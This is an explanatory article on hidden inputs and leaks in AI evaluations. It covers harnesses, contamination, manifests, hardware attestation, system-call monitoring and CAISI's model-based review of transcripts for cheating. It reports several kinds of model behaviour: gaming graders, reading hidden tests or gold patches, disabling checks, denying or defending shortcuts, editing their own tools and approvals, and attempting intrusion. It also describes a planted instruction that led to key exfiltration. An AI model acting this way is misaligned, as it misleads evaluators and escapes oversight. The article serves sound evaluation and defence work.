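# Detecting undeclared dependencies and data leakage in AI evaluations

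## What is an undeclared input to an AI evaluation?

An *undeclared input* is anything that can affect an AI evaluation's score but is missing from the description of the evaluation. In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system a set of tasks, score its output and report the result, usually as a percentage. Developers and governments use these scores to compare models, follow progress and help decide whether a model is safe to release. Each score comes with some description of what the system had to work with. For instance, a coding test might measure how many real software bugs a model can fix, given the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. If the model could also access the fix, because the training data contained it or because someone left a copy on the test machine, the score measures something else, and nobody can tell this from the score alone.

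### The parts of an evaluation

Early tests of language models needed little more than a question, an answer and a rule for marking it. Many current ones test agents, which are language models that work in steps: the model asks for an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, sees the result and chooses the next action. Five parts go into an agent's score:

- the *model*, the trained network that takes in text and returns text;
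- the *harness* (or scaffold), the software around the model that builds its prompts, gives it tools and runs the test;
- the *task data*, meaning the problems, their instructions and their reference answers;
- the *environment* in which the agent acts, with its files, installed programs and network connections;
- the *grader*, the program, model or person that turns the output into a score.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, expresses the relation between these parts in symbols. A harness *h* consists of three procedures: one builds the text that the model receives at each step, one carries out the chosen action and records what happened, and one decides when to stop. An agent is the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness. Running it on a task *x* produces a *trace* τ, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results, from which the grader computes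 a score *Y* = *R*ₓ(τ) between 0 and 1. The environment and the success criteria lie outside the harness (*When Agents Fail*, 2026). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the "agent harness", which lets the model act, from the "evaluation harness", which runs the tasks and collects the grades. Here, "harness" covers both.

So the score depends on all five parts, although leaderboards usually list only the model's name beside it. The other four can change the score a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a test made from changes to real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in another harness, Claude Code. That difference of 9.5 percentage points is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models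 when all were run in the standard harness.

The grader can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published computational results. A researcher at Anthropic then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults repaired and a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. (Both changes went in together, so the figures do not show how much each contributed.)

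Some inputs, such as time limits, are easy to overlook. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, reports that swapping one harness for another around the same OpenAI model lowered the score by up to 29.9 points on the repaired version of the test. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the apparent difference between harnesses was largely due to the time limit.

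### Declared and actual dependencies

Programmers have long had a version of this problem. Suppose a programmer writes a program that uses a package but forgets to add the package to the program's dependency list. The program still compiles because an earlier project left the package on that machine. When a colleague copies the program and the list to a clean machine, the program doesn't compile.

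Bazel's *Dependencies*, part of the manual for a software build tool, distinguishes a graph of *declared* dependencies from a graph of *actual* dependencies. A build is correct only if every actual dependency is also declared. In the manual's example, package *a* declares that it needs *b*, and *b* declares that it needs *c*. Someone then adds code to *a* that calls *c* directly, without declaring the dependency. Everything still builds because *b* brings in *c*. Months later, someone else changes *b* so that it no longer needs *c*, and *a* breaks. The error had been in *a* since the undeclared call was added, but it stayed hidden until *b* changed.

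An evaluation's counterpart to the dependency list is a *manifest*, a machine-readable list of everything the evaluators declare that the test uses, from the model version to the files in the environment. An auditor can compare the manifest with a record of what a run actually used. The other approach is *ablation*, rerunning the evaluation with one input removed or replaced and measuring how much the score changes. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, did this when it blocked its agents from Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks along with their answers. Performance fell by about 15%, according to *Background*, part of a series on cheating in evaluations published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

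The analogy is imperfect because undeclared inputs are harder to detect in an evaluation than in a software build. A build stops with an error message when a package is missing, but an evaluation still runs to the end when a hidden answer is missing. It returns a lower score that looks like any other, so nobody reports a bug. Even for software, according to Bazel, its checks for missing dependencies cannot be complete in all cases, and a build tool only has to keep track of files. An evaluation also depends on the model's training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

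Undeclared inputs can lower a score as well as raise it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, in many cases because the hidden tests enforce requirements that the instructions omit and a programmer could not reasonably infer. A model can therefore fail a task despite writing a sound solution. Most problems, though, come from inputs that raise scores, especially *leaks*. A leak is a route by which the answer, or information that reveals it, reaches the model being tested.

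### When leaks enter

An undeclared input can enter as early as training, if the model sees test items or their answers. This is called *training-time contamination*. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 bugs from public Python projects, and the fix that human programmers wrote for each bug, known as the *gold patch*, is also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem text. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the task's identification number.

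Someone building the harness can also introduce a leak. Terminal-Bench's organisers found that an agent called Pilot, from the company QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests during setup. QuantFlow said the upload was an accidental leftover from code it had adapted from its internal testing. The organisers removed the entry from the leaderboard and invited the company to resubmit. The model did not cause the leak, because setup came before its first step.

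*Run-time leaks* occur during the test. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must recover a secret string. CAISI discovered that its agents had found one of these strings in a configuration file that should not have contained it. Information from one run can also leak into later runs. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

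The last point at which an undeclared input can enter is scoring, because the reference answer must be stored somewhere the grader can use it. METR, an independent evaluation group whose findings CAISI quotes, observed models obtaining the answer or implementation that evaluators used to check the models' work. Designers can prevent this by keeping the grader out of the model's reach. *PLE* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, starts grading only after the agent has exited, and runs the grader outside the agent's container (the isolated software environment in which the agent ran).

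It is not always clear which kind of leak has occurred. In March 2026 an agent called ForgeCode led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. On some tasks its model worked from an instruction file that contained the answer. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, concluded from the traces that the developers had supplied the answers through the harness, and called it cheating by the developer. The leak would then be part of how the harness was built. According to Terminal-Bench, the agent wrote the file at the start of each run and in several cases downloaded the solution from the internet to put in it, which would make the leak part of the run. Stein and colleagues had only the parts of the files that appeared in the traces, so their evidence that the answers reached the model is much firmer than their evidence about who put them there. The penalty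 depends on who was responsible. The organisers take down a whole submission when the submitter cheated, but only set individual trials to zero when the model found a loophole. They treated ForgeCode as the second case.

### Solution contamination and grader gaming

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, divide cheating in evaluations into two categories. In *solution contamination*, a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. In *grader gaming*, a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to score well without accomplishing the task's purpose. CAISI gives an example of grader gaming from CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would use a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an unending stream of random data until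 the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

GPT-4o did that without hidden information, because the grader checked too little. The subject here is solution contamination, and grader gaming is included only where a hidden input causes it, for instance when an agent finds the hidden tests and writes code that only returns the expected values. CAISI uses "solution contamination" only for contamination at evaluation time and treats contamination of the training data separately, although the word "leak" covers both.

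Neither category depends on what the model was trying to do. CAISI argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent. An agent that finds the fix while looking through the version history out of habit spoils the measurement just as much as one that went looking for it.

### Presence, use and effect

"The benchmark leaked" can mean that the answer was available to the model (*presence*), that the model used it (*use*), or that using it changed the score (*effect*). An invented example shows how much these can differ.

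For example, a test might have 100 tasks, and in 30 of them the model can read a file containing the answer. The model opens the file in 20 of those tasks and passes all 20, but it would have passed only 12 of them without the file. It passes 38 of the remaining 80 tasks on its own, including 5 where it never opened the available answer file. The reported score is 58% (20 + 38). The true score, without the leak, is 50% (12 + 38).

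An auditor who wants to correct the reported score has to choose which passes to cancel:

| Passes that the auditor cancels | Tasks concerned | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58% |
| Wherever an answer was readable (presence) | 30 | 33% |
| Wherever the model read the answer (use) | 20 | 38% |
| Wherever the model passed only because of the answer (effect) | 8 | 50% |

Only the last row gives the true score, and it takes the most work. A search of the files shows whether the file was present, and a good trace can show whether the model used it. But no record of the original run contains the number 8, because it depends on what would have happened without the file. To find it, the auditor has to remove the file and rerun the tasks several times, since a model's results vary between runs. Leaving out the 20 tasks on which the model read the file gives 38 out of 80, or 47.5%, which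 is a little too low because those tasks happened to be easier for the model than the rest.

Terminal-Bench gives zero to any trial in which the agent found the solution online, which corresponds to the third row. This rule makes sense as a deterrent, but the resulting score probably underestimates the agent's ability, since some of those trials would have succeeded without it.

Real cases are less clear than the invented one, particularly about whether the agent used the input. CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified logs for agents that had looked at later versions of the code in the repository's history. Claude Opus 4 had done so in some instances, but never reviewed the fix for the bug it was working on. In one instance it found a later change to tests related to its bug, which offered some information about the fix but not the fix itself.

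### Leakage before language models

Researchers who use machine learning to make scientific predictions encountered the same problem earlier and called it data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, caused by how the researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The paper divides leakage into three types, with eight subtypes in all. In the first, the researchers fail to keep training and test data separate. In the second, the model uses information that it could not legitimately have. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. In the third, the test data differ from the cases that the scientific claim is about, as when researchers claim that a model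 works for new patients but test it on patients whose other samples were in the training set.

The first type corresponds to training-time contamination, and the second is close to a run-time leak. The third is broader than a leak as defined here, because a badly chosen test sample can inflate a score without any answer reaching the model.

The 2023 survey counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. Both counts cover only what reviewers in each field happened to report, so they don't measure the overall rate. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect the total is a vast underestimate, because in many fields where researchers have looked systematically, most of the studies they sampled had the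 error.

Leakage can reverse a finding. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed the papers on predicting civil wars that claimed complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared when they corrected the leakage. They write in the running list that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. They propose a 21-question "model info sheet" on which researchers must argue that each type of leakage is absent.

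## What should an evaluation declare, and what does a declaration prove?

A manifest is plainer than an info sheet. It lists facts that other people can check or use to set up the same test. SWE-bench Verified had no clear list of this kind, so for some time CAISI ran a different test from other evaluators.

In 2025, while searching its logs for cheating, CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, realised that its agents had internet access on SWE-bench Verified and other evaluators' agents did not. An agent with internet access can look up the benchmark's public bug fixes. The documentation was unclear about which setting was right. According to NIST, CAISI staff learned what other evaluators were doing by reading the transcripts they had posted. Without those transcripts, the two sets of scores would still have looked comparable.

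CAISI then decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline. In hacking evaluations, it lets agents install software packages and visit a list of approved sites, because it had seen agents use the internet for legitimate work, such as reading documentation. It also asked each benchmark's developers to publish what the model should have access to and which rules the prompt should contain.

### A manifest for one coding task

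Here is a short manifest for an invented task, in which an agent has to fix a bug in a library that reads dates. The entries marked "hash" are fingerprints that a program computes from a file's contents. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the fingerprint changes too. (Real hashes are much longer.)

```
task:             dateparse-0412, published 2026-09-01
model:            example-model, version 2026-10-14
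                  training data up to 2026-03 (developer's statement)
other models:     none
harness:          example-harness 2.3.1
instructions, in load order:
                  1. system prompt              hash 7c1e...
                  2. AGENTS.md in the project   hash 09ab...
                  3. bug report                 hash e52d...
tools:            shell, file editor            hash 41f0...
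network:          blocked, except calls to the model
image:            hash b83a...
mounted files:    /project, one snapshot, no version history
dataset:          hash 5d97...
memory:           none; new container for every run
retrieval index:  none
limits:           60 minutes, 200 steps, 120 seconds per command
grader:           grade.py, hash c6e4...; 14 hidden tests,
                  copied in after the agent exits
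not observable:   training data; text the provider adds to the prompt
```

Several of these lines follow the list of mandatory harness fields in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026). The others cover the parts of an evaluation outside the harness.

The model's version and the two dates help readers assess training-time contamination. The task appeared five months after the training data end, so the fix was probably not in the training data, provided the developer's statement is accurate and the fix was not public before the task was. The declaration has a line for other models because some harnesses give part of the work to a second model, and a stronger second model would otherwise raise the score without being reported alongside it.

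A manifest should list instruction files by name and in load order, since a later file can qualify or contradict an earlier one. Harnesses load some files automatically. Claude Code, for example, reads CLAUDE.md files from the project and from the user's own settings, so a note that an evaluator wrote for other work could end up in a test. In the ForgeCode case, the answers reached the model through an instruction file. An accurate manifest would have listed it as an extra file that the benchmark did not supply.

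The wording of the instructions can also change what a test measures. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench forbade models to look up additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. Models that obeyed the rule had less information than models that ignored it. For safety tests the effect can be very large. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured its models' propensity to compromise computers outside the scope of their task. That propensity could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced the research setup with the harness and system prompt of its released product. The figure comes from one evaluation and may not carry over to others, but a reader of either result would need to know which setup produced it.

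The tool and network lines show how an agent could fetch a gold patch during the run. Gertler and colleagues want a list of the tools that were switched on, with their exact definitions, because a harness can be compatible with a tool that the agent didn't have. Tests of web search need more detailed network rules than "blocked".

The next three entries cover run-time leaks through files: the image (the saved copy of programs and files from which each container starts), the mounted files and the dataset. Pilot's uploaded folder of tests would have appeared here as an extra mount. A hash alone would not have revealed the secret string that CAISI's agents found in a Cybench configuration file, because an image containing the string still has a valid hash. An auditor has to look at the contents to find such a string.

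Memory and retrieval can add answers to the context without any action by the agent. Claude Code can keep automatic notes from one session to the next, so a second attempt may start with what the agent learned in the first. A retrieval index is a searchable store of documents from which the harness copies passages into the prompt. If the index contains web pages that discuss the benchmark, the harness can copy a solution into the prompt.

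Limits explain some differences in results, even though they don't leak answers. The difference between harnesses on Terminal-Bench, for example, mostly went away with more time. Claude Code stops a shell command after 120 seconds by default, but users can raise this to 600, so a three-minute test suite finishes only under the higher setting. The grader's entry gives the grader version, which matters when a fault like CORE-Bench's rejection of rounded numbers turns up later. The entry also shows that the hidden tests stay out of the agent's reach.

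### Proposals for a standard form

Gertler and colleagues divide a harness into eight components, including memory, tools, sandboxing (the technical limits on what the agent can reach) and permissions (what it may do within those limits without asking). They list 15 mandatory fields, of which 12 describe a release of the harness and 3 describe a single run's starting configuration, any material changes during the run, and its final state.

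The run fields are there because agents increasingly edit their own tools and settings. In one of the paper's examples, an agent first changes a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval step for that tool. A description written at release would include none of these changes. Claude Code, which the paper uses as its illustration, produces none of the three run records automatically, although an auditor could reconstruct some of the changes from its logs.

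The specification also requires whoever fills it in to declare any parts that nobody can observe and any recording failures. Otherwise, an empty "memory" field could mean either that the agent had no memory or that nobody checked, and an auditor would treat the two very differently. The last line of the example manifest lists training-time contamination as unresolved, so that readers don't assume it was ruled out.

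For evaluations, the main gap in this specification is that it covers neither the model's training data nor the environment the agent works on, such as the code it is fixing. Many known leaks came through these parts. The evidence for the eight components comes from coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues call the components' use outside coding a hypothesis. Some of the scores they cite are weak evidence. They describe Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 2% with one harness and 12% with another on SWE-Bench Mobile as a sixfold difference, but the test had 50 tasks, so the model solved one task with the first harness and six with the second. The comparison also did not hold computing effort equal.

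AI bills of materials come closer to covering the data. They extend the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds fields for the hashes of the model, container and output, the sources of the model's training data, and the settings it ran with. The paper's software fills in much of this automatically by listing installed packages before the run and intercepting whatever the program loads during it.

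They tested it on a program that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated version of the secure computing environments that researchers use for sensitive data. They report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" and a 63% reduction in manual oversight. The study used agents to compile the list, but the cancer program was neither an agent nor a language model. The purpose was to reproduce results and find vulnerable software. If a dataset contained a leaked answer, such a list would show the dataset but not the answer. Still, intercepting what a program loads is close to what an evaluation needs, because it catches dependencies that nobody remembered to write down.

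Government guidance is less specific. In January 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of voluntary practices: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. In July, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from an international network of evaluators, still referred readers to the draft for advice on harness design and sandbox settings. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

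The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It is now taking comments on a later draft until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A separate NIST draft on public documentation, AI 300-1, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for a harness's approval steps or execution rules.

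A declaration can also cover the assumptions behind an evaluation. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts. They list ten assumptions, three about existing models and seven about forecasting future ones. One is that evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. Another is that a model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task it represents. They argue that development of a high-risk system should stop if the developer cannot justify such assumptions. They also think that many of the assumptions cannot be justified well at present, so the rule would restrict development immediately.

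In these safety tests, undeclared inputs that lower a score are more dangerous than those that raise it. A leaked answer makes a model look more capable than it is, which at worst causes a false alarm, but a short time limit or a missing tool can make a dangerous model look safe. None of Barnett and Thiergart's ten assumptions is specifically about leaks, but a manifest would give reviewers some of the facts they need to judge the assumption about a model's full abilities.

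An evaluation could include a short justification beside each manifest entry that might contain an answer. Anyone with an image can check its hash, but somebody has to give reasons for the claim that nothing in the image reveals the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan's info sheet prompts researchers to give such reasons, though a reader still needs the files to find out whether they are true.

### How attestation works

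A manifest can also be false. An evaluator may list one version of a model and run another, by mistake or on purpose. *Attestation* addresses this with a cryptographically signed statement of which code, model and data a machine loaded for a run.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer who will not hand over its model and an auditor who will not hand over its test, on a computer that belongs to neither. It relies on an *enclave*, a sealed-off environment inside a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter what is inside. An audit then goes as follows:

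1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one secret. The hardware hashes the image and signs the hash together with the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check this signed statement before they send anything.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test code and data, so that only the enclave can open them.
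4. The enclave decrypts and hashes all three, runs the test code on the model and computes a single result.
5. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

If *M* is the model, *C* the test code, *D* the test data, *R* the result and *h* the hash function, the published statement amounts to

sign(*h*(image), *h*(*M*), *h*(*C*), *h*(*D*), *R*).

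Someone who later uses the model can ask for a similar statement showing that the model answering them has the hash *h*(*M*). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the three parts of the check in step 2. The signature must trace back to the hardware's manufacturer. The hash must match a reference manifest that the checker trusts. The statement must include a fresh random number chosen by the checker, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

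Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They compressed it so that it would fit into the enclave's memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs such models:

| | Enclave, compressed model | GPU, uncompressed model |
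|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 51.4% correct | 58.9% correct |
| Summaries, similarity to a reference | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave, and the enclave roughly doubles that. Speed would be a bigger obstacle for agents. At 1.84 tokens per second, a million tokens take more than six days, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU. Most of the overhead comes from running the model on a general-purpose processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave that includes a GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times. At the time of their work, however, such enclaves could not span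 several GPUs, which the largest models need.

The scores show another difficulty. The attested result belongs to the compressed model, and the protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the full one. It cannot prove that the two would score the same, and on MMLU they were 7.5 points apart. (The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, which explains part of the gap.)

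### What the signature covers

Attestation rules out some errors. If someone replaces the model or the test data after the run, the hashes will no longer match the published ones, and an auditor who mixes up two versions will notice. These guarantees depend on the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have broken several kinds of enclave.

A matching hash shows only that a file is the declared one. Suppose the date-parsing task ran in an enclave and someone had left the gold patch in a forgotten folder of the image. The image's hash would still be b83a..., as declared, and every check would pass. The checks would also pass if the developer had trained the model on the fix, because the weights would still match their declared hash. Somebody has to open a file to find out whether it is clean, and in this protocol the public cannot open the model or the test because both stay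 encrypted.

The list can also be incomplete. The hardware signs the hash of the starting image plus whatever the software inside passes to it for signing. If the test code receives an input that it doesn't pass on, such as a reply from an outside tool, the signed statement won't include it. Someone who reads the code could notice the omission, but here too the code may be secret. The problem hardly arose in the prototype's three tests, which were simple prompts and replies, but it would arise constantly with an agent that installs packages and calls outside services.

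Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general result that applies here. Two histories of the same run can have identical manifests, agent logs and signatures. In one, the agent used only what the manifest lists. In the other, it also fetched a file by a route that nothing recorded. A rule that uses only these records must give both histories the same verdict, and "complete" would be wrong for the second. The only sound verdict is therefore "undecidable". Disproof is much easier, because one reliable record of an outside connection is enough to refute "network: blocked".

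Zhao proposes stating claims so that records can settle them. Such a claim specifies the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records used to check it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. "Network: blocked" describes a configuration, which shows what the agent could do, not what it did. A checkable version might read: "In these 50 runs, the agent's container made no outside connection except to the model, according to the log of a firewall that the agent and its developers cannot edit. One such connection makes the claim false." Even this version works only if all traffic has to pass through the firewall.

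### Secrecy, effort and self-description

Companies have reasons not to publish a full manifest. They may regard parts of a harness's design as trade secrets, and publishing the test files would put the answers into the next model's training data. Gertler and colleagues reply that a company can publish hashes and keep the files for auditors it authorises. They cite software bills of materials, which became US government policy through a presidential order, as evidence that partial disclosure can make a supply chain auditable. That precedent is somewhat weak, since Radanliev and colleagues cite research in which different tools produced different lists for the same software. Publishing only hashes also leaves the work of finding leaks to a few auditors instead of the public. Public logs allowed outsiders to assess how a loophole in SWE-bench's version history had affected its leaderboard.

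Another fair objection is that this documentation takes effort, particularly for small groups, and a document maintained by hand soon goes out of date. Gertler and colleagues want software to generate the description from the configuration where possible, and they limit the run record to material changes rather than every tool call. They found no law that requires such a record. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, but these duties start only in December 2027 and don't prescribe a common format for harnesses. Leaderboards could do more in the near term by refusing entries without a manifest, and so could large buyers.

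The hardest objection to answer is that a system which writes its own description can leave things out. An agent that can switch off an approval step may also be able to keep the change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues accept this and ask for records that the agent cannot write to. These would be made at the point where a change takes effect and compared with what an independent observer sees. Signing the agent's own log does not replace such records. Zhao cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. The log was hash-chained, so each entry included a hash of the previous one to reveal later edits. The hash chain flagged none of the 28, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

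## How can an auditor see what a test run actually used?

An auditor often has no outside log to work from. CAISI, for example, searched for cheating in transcripts it had collected for other purposes. Some records of a run are more trustworthy than others. From least to most trustworthy, they are the agent's own account of its work, the trace, copies of the files in the environment, and logs from the operating system and network software.

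Suppose that, in the invented date-parsing task, someone has left the corrected library in a cache folder. The project also contains a script that compares the agent's version with the cached one and prints only the number of dates on which they differ. If the agent keeps running the script and changing its code until the number is zero, it has used the gold patch without seeing it.

| Record | What it would contain |
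|---|---|
| The agent's final message | A statement that the bug is fixed |
| Trace | The command that ran the script, and its output: "3 of 40 dates differ" |
| File snapshot from before the run | The corrected library in the cache folder |
| System-call log | The script opening the corrected library several times |
| Network log | Calls to the model and nothing else |

In the trace, running the script looks like ordinary testing. The snapshot shows that a cached copy of the fix was present, but not that anything opened it. The system-call log shows that the script opened it. Together, the log and the trace establish that the agent used the fix. None of these records shows whether the agent would have fixed the bug without it. To find out, someone has to rerun the task with the cached copy removed.

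### The agent's own account

An agent's own account of what it did is easy to get, but it is least reliable when the agent has broken a rule. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of cheating in its hacking evaluations, where a model has to find a hidden string in a simulated environment. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was a shortcut to the goal and was either outside the task's scope or against the rules. Models did not reliably report such actions when asked. CyberScoop reports that under 50% of models acknowledged them, and that models often defended the shortcut as acceptable when challenged.

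AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so an auditor cannot rely on that reasoning to reveal cheating. A model's denial is very weak evidence that it did not cheat, but an admission is still a useful lead because the auditor can check it against the trace.

### Traces and file snapshots

A trace is better evidence because it records each action as it happens, regardless of what the agent later reports, but it is incomplete. Some model providers return the reasoning only in encrypted form, so an auditor can see the actions but no stated purpose for them. The larger problem is that a trace records nothing smaller than a single action. If the agent runs a script, the trace contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened.

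A file snapshot taken before the run shows what the agent could have read, and one taken afterward shows what changed. Neither shows which files the agent opened, because reading a file doesn't change its contents.

Someone also has to recognise the leak among the files, and it may not look like an answer. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses. The model has to interview a customer, played by another model, to find out what the customer wants. One of the log files was called "events-usersim.jsonl", and the name alone would have revealed that the customer was simulated. The researchers therefore gave the model access to each of its own log files individually, but not to the rest of the folder.

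### System calls and network traffic

A program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. The operating system can log these calls whether the agent makes them itself or runs a script that does.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on this principle. The tool runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. It then summarizes each run by listing the commands executed, files read or written and hosts contacted, with a count for each.

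In one of their tests, an agent had to pick out the invented references in a bibliography. It ran a few lines of code that looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of academic publications. The trace records this as a single action, but the log shows 35 connections. The agent then tried a script for searching Google Scholar. The trace contains the command and an error message, and the log shows that the script contacted no host and opened none of the task's files. So an auditor can also use the log to clear an action that looks suspicious in the trace.

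The trace and the log differ most when a script does something other than what its name suggests. In a security test, Bühler and colleagues added an instruction to the agent's guidance files to run a script that supposedly refreshed a cache. The trace recorded one command, which finished without an error, but the log showed a program opening the user's private key and connecting to an outside server. The trace would look just as harmless if a script opened a reference solution during an evaluation.

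The tool also found leaks in an existing benchmark. SkillsBench gives agents practical tasks with written guidance and grades the results with automatic tests. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 of its tasks three times with each of three models and examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed. In 6 of them, the agent had read the test files used for grading. In 2, it had run the benchmark's own reference solution instead of working out the result. All of these cases came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which accounted for 27 of the 88. The leaks couldn't be detected from the pass rates, since every run had passed. These figures don't give a rate for the whole benchmark because they leave out every combination with a failed run.

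System logs have their own blind spots:

- The condensed list names the host that an agent contacted, but not the page. An agent reading a library's documentation on GitHub looks the same as one reading the bug fix there.
- A program that searches a folder for a word opens every file in it, so a leaked answer can appear in the log although the model never saw its contents.
- If the model's provider runs a web search on its own servers, the log on the test machine shows only a call to the provider.

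Automatic rules applied to these logs miss what happens inside the permitted area. In the security tests, the agent carried out the planted attack in 18 runs, and AgentSpy's rules caught 14 of them, with no false alarms in the 32 other runs. All four misses were harmful changes to a settings file inside the agent's own workspace. Such rules could also miss an agent reading a gold patch in the project folder, because agents are supposed to read that folder.

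The monitoring seems to add little running time. Bühler and colleagues made twelve comparisons, each of ten runs with the tools and ten without, and found no significant difference in running time. But the times varied so much that only a large slowdown would have been detectable.

Network monitoring can also raise an alarm during a run. In a July 2026 case, unusual outgoing data transfers led AISI staff to check what an agent was doing, and they found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 by scanning the traces automatically and having experts read them. In another case, AISI had set up a hacking task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and a security alert revealed the attempt.

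### How CAISI reviews its traces

Even when traces contain the evidence, somebody has to find it, and CAISI had too many for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system it built, in which three language models review each trace. A reviewer model receives three things:

- a rubric listing the known ways of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what counts and what does not, and a category for anything else;
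- the full trace, including the instructions and the results of each tool call;
- the score that the original grader gave, and the intended solution, such as the gold patch or a write-up of a hacking challenge.

Each reviewer names any category that applies, gives its confidence from 1 to 10, explains its reasons and lists the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can find them. The system averages the scores, and CAISI reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

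Designers of hacking challenges hide the secret string in many different ways, so a legitimate solution can look like cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewers raised far fewer false alarms once they could compare a run with the intended solution. But solution files can end up in a model's training data, so CAISI suggests that developers could share them only on request.

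CAISI deliberately started with reviewers that flagged too much. For instance, it asked them to flag every internet search, then refined the rubric by reading what they flagged. Cases where the three models disagreed showed which rules were unclear. Rewriting the task instructions also helped, since a reviewer can't judge whether an agent broke a rule if the instructions don't state it clearly.

Hamin and Edelman report how often cheating led to a pass:

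| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found secret strings or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
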